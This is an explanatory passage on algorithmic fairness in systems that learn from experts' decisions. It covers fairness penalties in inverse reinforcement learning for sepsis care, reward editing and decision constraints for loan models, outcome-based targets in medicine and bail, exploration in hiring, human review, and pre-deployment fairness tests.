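Doctors make a series of decisions about each patient, and early decisions can affect later ones. Comparing treatment rates decision by decision could therefore miss unfairness that builds up over time. *Fair Policy Learning* (Liu, 2021) proposes comparing the total value a policy has for each group. The designer imposes an idea of fairness with a penalty, whereas FairIRL infers the experts' own. The system in Liu's approach learns everything else from the experts.

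The penalty, Fair-COCCO, measures how strongly a system's decisions depend on protected attributes. Ordinary covariance detects only straight-line relationships. Fair-COCCO uses kernels, which are functions that measure similarity, to capture relationships of any shape, and in theory it is zero only when there is no dependence. It can handle attributes such as age without dividing people into bands.

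It can also protect several attributes at once. Suppose a bank approves every Black man and white woman and refuses every Black woman and white man. If the four groups are the same size, the bank approves half the applicants of each race and half of each sex. The disparity appears only when race and sex are checked together.

In *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (2022), Liu, van Breugel and colleagues applied a later version to real clinicians' decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a neural network to predict whether the clinicians would intervene. The network was 82% accurate, with an equal opportunity gap of 5 points between men and women. Adding the penalty reduced the gap to about zero and lowered accuracy by 1 point. The original gap was small, and its standard deviation across runs was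 3 points.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduced any bias in the experts' demonstrations. But the penalty would also remove a difference that had a medical reason missing from the records, such as blood pressure in the earlier example.

For sequences of decisions, Liu's thesis introduces Fair-PoLe, an offline form of IRL that requires neither repeated planning nor experiments on patients. A neural network learns the action values *Q* of maximum causal entropy IRL directly from the clinicians' choices. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from *Q* gives the reward for each action, and the discounted sum of these rewards over a patient's stay is the stay's value. Fair-PoLe imitates the clinicians while penalizing any dependence between this value and the patient's sex among patients with the same final outcome.

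The data covered 19,585 patients in intensive care. Every four hours, the clinicians chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The table shows how often each method matched their choices and how much the value of treatment depended on sex (lower is better), with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Method | Actions matched | Dependence on sex (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
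| Behavioural cloning | 84.2% | 2.97 ± 2.12 |
| Cloning with a preference for sparse rewards | 85.3% | 3.12 ± 4.99 |
| Fairness penalty on each action | 81.3% | 3.23 ± 2.57 |
| Fair-PoLe, with simulated next states | 78.1% | 2.76 ± 2.18 |
| Fair-PoLe, with recorded next states | 79.4% | 2.65 ± 1.69 |

The averages are in the order Liu expected, with the penalty on single actions doing worst and Fair-PoLe doing best. But the differences in dependence are much smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that Fair-PoLe made treatment fairer. The drop in agreement with the clinicians is clearer, since Fair-PoLe matched about 5 percentage points fewer of their actions than cloning did.

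A deeper problem is that an inferred reward can be a misleading measure of fairness. If the network adds the same number to *Q* for every action in women's states, the estimated value of women's treatment rises, but the probability of each treatment stays the same because it depends only on differences between actions. The penalty could therefore fall without any change in how the system treats anyone. And if the clinicians cared less about some symptoms in women, the inferred reward could reflect that, so equal values would not mean equally good care. Liu warns against using these methods as a "certificate" of fairness, because fairness measures do not rule out blatantly unfair practices.

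## Correcting inherited bias and testing the result

Once a bank has traced a group weight to prejudice or a mistaken belief, the smallest change it can make is to edit the inferred reward. It can also constrain the system's decisions, train the system on a measured outcome instead of the officer's judgement, or collect data that the officer's decisions would never have produced.

### Editing the reward

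The officer in the earlier example deducts 0.8 from the score of every applicant in group B. The bank can include group membership as a feature when it fits the reward, then set that feature's weight to zero. Applicants with a creditworthiness of 1 then have a 73% chance of approval in both groups. Deleting the group from the records before fitting left a gap of 6.5 points, because the postcode weight absorbed part of the penalty. When the records include the group, the penalty falls on the group weight and the postcode weight stays near zero. The bank therefore needs to know applicants' groups to train the system, even though the finished system never uses them.

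This edit is easy to make and explain, but it works only if the group weight contains all of the bias and nothing else. Suppose a different officer deducts 0.8 for a southern postcode, whatever the applicant's group. This officer's group weight is already zero, yet at a creditworthiness of 1 the officer approves 69% of group A and 59% of group B. The bank could also remove the postcode weight, but it would then have to decide whether the officer used each of the other features to predict repayment or to keep people out, and a feature such as the length of a credit history may do both.

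An officer may also judge the same fact differently in each group, for example by deducting 1 point for a missed payment in group A and 2 in group B. Setting the weight on group membership to zero doesn't correct that. The bank would have to fit separate weights for each group and then apply one set to everybody.

Unrecorded information causes the opposite problem. If the weight on group B reflects debts to relatives that one officer asked about, setting that weight to zero removes the model's only information about those debts.

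Correcting a bias by editing weights also requires a weight that represents the bias. If a weight applies to belonging to group B, rather than to approving someone from group B, it adds the same amount to the reward for approval and refusal, so removing it changes no decision. A neural network may have no single weight to remove. Editing is safest for single decisions with a few named features, where the recorded decisions determine the weights well.

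### Learning the correction

In *Learning Representational Disparities*, Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) automate this kind of edit. They use a small neural network to represent two decision-makers, the real one and a fairer one who differs as little as possible. Both use the same hidden units, but the fairer one has extra units that represent the difference. They train the network to reproduce the recorded decisions, predict the outcome that follows each decision, equalize that outcome across groups, and keep the weights on the extra units small.

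In the simplest case, one extra unit adds the product of two weights to the score of everyone in group B. Cancelling a deduction of 0.8 requires a product of 0.8, and the sum of the two weights is smallest when both are √0.8, or about 0.89. The network therefore learns to add back exactly what the officer deducted. The proof assumes that group membership is independent of all other features, so it does not cover proxies, which are the main difficulty with real files.

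The method can also compensate for unfairness after the decision. Suppose a housing agency gives vouchers to 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, and a voucher raises anyone's chance of finding a home by 60 percentage points. Landlords discriminate, which lowers minority applicants' chances by 6 points with or without a voucher. The total gap in the chance of finding a home is 0.6 × 10 + 6 = 12 points. Equalizing the voucher rates leaves the 6 points that landlords cause. To close the gap, the agency would have to give vouchers to minority applicants 10 points more often than to majority applicants.

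Ravishankar and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets. They used labels such as "high income" as the human decisions and generated the later outcomes artificially. On the Adult income data, when unfairness in the outcome added to unfairness in the decision, their method left a gap of 7.0 points between men and women, compared with 12.0 for an older method that only makes decisions independent of gender.

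The learned correction relied mainly on whether the records listed someone as a husband, which is a proxy for gender. In one run it narrowed the gap by lowering men's scores, which does not help women. Ravishankar and colleagues intend the learned difference as advice for human decision-makers, but they did not test it with any.

### Constraining the decisions

A designer can leave the reward alone and limit what the system may do with it:

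$$\max_\pi \; w\cdot\mu(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|P(\text{approve}\mid A) - P(\text{approve}\mid B)\big| \le \text{tolerance}$$

The constraint applies to the decisions themselves, so it works whichever feature carried the bias. For a batch of loan applications, a linear program like FairIRL's can find the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The bank has to choose the measure and the tolerance, or infer them from experts it trusts.

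But the system still maximizes the biased reward within the limits it is given. Suppose every applicant has a creditworthiness of 0.3, so that an officer without the bias would approve them more often than refuse them. The reward that the bank learned after deleting the group scores approval at 0.14 in the north and −0.34 in the south. A system that always takes the higher-scoring decision approves only northerners, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If it must approve equal shares of both groups and sees only postcodes, it has to treat the two postcodes alike. Approving everyone scores −0.10 on average, so the best permitted policy is to refuse everyone. This makes the approval rates equal, but the 20% of group B who would have received loans are now refused.

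A bank can avoid this by editing the reward first and using the constraint as a safeguard. The constraint may still force equal rates where a real difference in need or risk justifies unequal ones. Equal opportunity avoids this problem in some cases, but selective labels make it hard to measure.

When a system learns by acting, fairness during the learning itself can be expensive. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a rule that forbids a system from choosing one action more often than another unless its long-term value is higher:

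$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a\mid s) \ge \pi(a'\mid s)$$

The rule must hold at every step, with high probability, even while the system is still learning the values. In hiring, a firm could not target one group of applicants over another until it had good evidence that doing so was better in the long run.

They proved that any learner that follows this rule may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states. Their example is a row of states in which one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. The learner can find out whether going forward is worthwhile only by reaching the last state. An ordinary learner can get there by going forward every time, but one that follows the rule must choose each action half the time, because it has no evidence that either is better. Reaching the last state then takes 1,022 steps on average with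 10 states, and more than a billion with 30.

Allowing slightly unequal probabilities still leaves the learning time exponential in the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces this to polynomial time by allowing the learner to favour actions that are only slightly worse. Its learning time still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which they prove is unavoidable. With two actions, this exponential factor is about a thousand when γ is 0.9 and 2<sup>100</sup> when γ is 0.99.

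A bank that trains on old files and then deploys a fixed policy avoids this drawback, because some optimal policy always satisfies the rule. The example also doesn't apply to one-step loan decisions, which don't affect later states. Later methods such as Fair-PoLe also learn from existing records, but they provide no guarantees about any single decision.

The rule also takes the reward as given. Given the biased officer's reward, the rule would forbid a system from approving borderline group B applicants more often than refusing them.

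### Replacing the expert's judgement with an outcome

If the experts' judgement is the problem, a designer can train the system on something the experts did not decide. In the case of knee X-rays, radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades miss something inside it, in which case a system trained to copy radiologists would miss it too.

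Researchers instead trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported. They used 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 patients and tested the network on 1,295 other patients.

| Severity measure taken into account | Remaining racial gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
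| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, so it had found physical signs that the grades leave out, not just learned to recognize Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them. Networks trained on diverse patients explained on average 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, but a network trained on an equally large set without Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much.

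In a simulation where surgery required both severe pain and severe damage, using the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement from 11% to 22%. The study did not follow patients to see whether the extra operations would help them. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used.

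Bail decisions offer a similar opportunity, because courts learn what released defendants go on to do. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a system to predict this and compared its choices with those of judges. They had no outcomes for the defendants whom judges detained. One way to address this is to start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, have the system detain the riskiest of them until it is as strict as a stricter judge, and compare the results. This method needs outcomes only for people whom a judge released.

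In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the system could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while detaining the same share of defendants as the judges, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These figures assume that the system makes the decisions, but judges who receive its predictions may not follow them.

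An outcome can be independent of the expert and still be unfair. The standard example is a health care algorithm that used cost as a substitute for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a programme of extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

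To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias arose because unequal access to care kept spending on Black patients low for their level of illness.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. By one measure, changing the target in this way reduced the bias by 86%.

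Patients report their own pain, but their medical costs also depend on how hospitals and insurers treat them. For the same reason, a bank should check whether its own staff affect repayment records before it trains a model on them.

### Collecting the data that experts never produced

Selective labels remain a problem even when the outcome is fair. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, argue that most hiring algorithms make this worse, because they select people from groups with a proven record and never learn about the others. Their algorithm instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's estimated chance of success, a technique known as an upper confidence bound.

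Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 applicants of one kind and hired 12% of them, and 10 of another kind and hired 10%. If the bonus is one standard error, the first kind scores 12 + 1.6 = 13.6% and the second scores 10 + 9.5 = 19.5%, so the firm interviews more of the second kind. After 200 interviews with the second kind, their bonus has shrunk to about 2 points. The firm keeps selecting them if 15% of those interviews led to a hire, but goes back to the first kind if only 8% did.

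The researchers used applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company that rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs alone. Only 10% of those interviewed received an offer, according to MIT Sloan. One algorithm learned from past data and stayed fixed, another updated itself with new hiring outcomes, and the third also used the bonus. The algorithm with the bonus selected candidates who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those chosen by the company's own screening. Li and colleagues found that the other two algorithms also raised the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. They also found that exploration helped the system detect simulated changes in applicants' quality.

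Because the study used past applications, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to applicants the company never interviewed. They also measured success by whether an applicant received and accepted an offer. If the interviewers were biased, the algorithm would learn that some good applicants rarely get offers, and more interviews would only reinforce that prediction. Data on job performance would be a better test.

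Exploring also conflicts with Jabbari and colleagues' rule. An uncertainty bonus favours the less familiar applicants before anyone knows they are better, which the rule forbids. The conflict seems tolerable for interviews, since a mistake wastes a few hours. A loan to someone who can't repay may leave the borrower in debt, so a bank should explore with small loans to borderline applicants.

### Leaving a person to review the system

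Many organizations let a person make the final decision. A reviewer may know something that isn't in the file, but a biased reviewer can also bring back the disparity the designers removed. Ravishankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given apparently fair predictions departed from them in systematically biased ways.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show how this can happen even if the reviewer tries to be accurate. Suppose a reviewer expects men to average 60 on a test and women 50, when both average 60. A system that ignores gender reports only the overall average of 60, which is 5 more than the reviewer expected. A reviewer who is equally unsure about both groups raises both estimates by 5, to 65 and 55, and the gap of 10 remains. A reviewer who is less sure about men raises the estimate for men more. If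 the reviewer's beliefs about men have four times the variance of those about women, the estimates become 68 and 52, and the gap grows to 16. A system that reports separate averages for men and women would correct the mistake.

Gillis and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate others' scores on a mathematics test from their age, gender and education, and from the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates than men on average, although women had done better. When it covered only people of the same gender, the difference in estimates was indistinguishable from zero. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that hiding a person's group, such as gender, from a system can be a mistake if its users can still see it.

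Reviewers also respond to how a system presents its advice. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes economist Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges already received a risk category for each defendant. In 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Lenient decisions rose by 50% among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, although the risk assessment had not changed. Just above the cut-off, where the law gave no recommendation, the rate of lenient decisions did not change. Albright thinks the law allowed judges to share the blame if a release went wrong. The findings don't cover racial disparities, but they show that we can't assume reviewers decide independently of a system's advice.

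A newer idea is to warn reviewers about a system's bias. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal training to make parole decisions about fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. By design, half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group's cases were decided more accurately.

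| Condition | Decisions per participant | Reported average gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But the number of decisions doubled from one condition to the next, and a gap measured from fewer decisions tends to be larger, even for someone with no bias. The last column shows the average gap for an unbiased person who decides 60% of cases correctly, which is about how well the participants did in every condition. Chance alone would produce the same decline. The researchers report a simulation that found no significant effect from the different numbers of questions, but that result is hard to reconcile with this calculation.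 The experiment therefore provides no good evidence about whether the charts reduced bias. A better version would use the same number of decisions in each condition and record which group each error favoured.

Human review is most useful where the reviewer can get information that the system lacks. Reviewers should record that information whenever they overrule the system, so that the organization can check whether the overruled cases turn out better.

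### Testing the finished system

One way to test the correction is to compare the system's decisions with the expert's on new cases and study the disagreements. In the loan example, the system and the officer should disagree mainly about group B. If they agree everywhere, the correction has failed, and if they disagree widely about group A, the system has probably lost some of the officer's skill.

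**A bank should report group measures with confidence intervals.** Suppose its system approves 75% of 200 applicants from group A who would repay and 69% of 200 from group B. The gap is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 15. The difference is not statistically significant, but a gap of 15 points remains possible. With 5,000 such applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 8. If the bank can tolerate a gap of at most 10 points, it should treat the first result as inconclusive and accept the second. It should repeat the calculation for combinations of groups, such as Black women. To include people whom officers would have refused, the bank needs repayment outcomes from a random sample of them.

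Joe Collier's test at St George's, which changes one attribute at a time, takes minutes and can reveal direct discrimination. But passing it proves little, because the loan system that never sees the group gives identical answers when a tester changes the group, yet its postcode weight still favours group A. Testers should also change the postcode, the name and other likely proxies. Kusner and Loftus, in an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, warn that experiments which change only a name can underestimate discrimination. They recommend using a causal model of how group membership affects the other facts in a file, and checking how far the conclusions depend on things nobody measured.

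A system's bias can change in another population, so testing the system on one is useful. If the bank takes the same postcode-based system to a town where 80% of group B live in the north and 80% of group A in the south, the bias reverses. At a creditworthiness of 1, the system approves 61% of group A and 67% of group B. A system may also fail because a new population has different needs. The X-ray network, for example, did less well when its training data contained no Black patients. Testing on later years is useful for the same reason.

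The test should compare the system with the people it would replace at the same overall approval rate, because a system that approves more people will wrongly refuse fewer even if its judgement is no better. If people will review the system's decisions, the test should compare people alone, the system alone, and people using the system on comparable cases. The bank should run the system alongside its officers for a time without letting it affect anyone, and compare their errors in each group.

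The bank should write down its limits before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to explain away a failure afterwards. These results should stop deployment:

| Result | What has to happen before another attempt |
|---|---|
| Changing only the group makes decisions worse for one group, without a justification that the bank has verified | Find and remove the cause, then repeat all the tests |
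| The confidence interval for a group gap extends beyond the limit | Collect more cases if the result is uncertain, or correct the system if the gap is clearly too large |
| One group suffers more serious errors than under the human decision-makers | Correct the system, even if its average accuracy is higher |
| The outcome used for training or testing depends on unequal treatment | Find a better outcome, and recalculate the results |
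| The system passes in one population and fails in another | Keep it out of the second population until it passes there |
| Reviewers widen the gap when they use the system | Change the advice or the review process, and test them together again |
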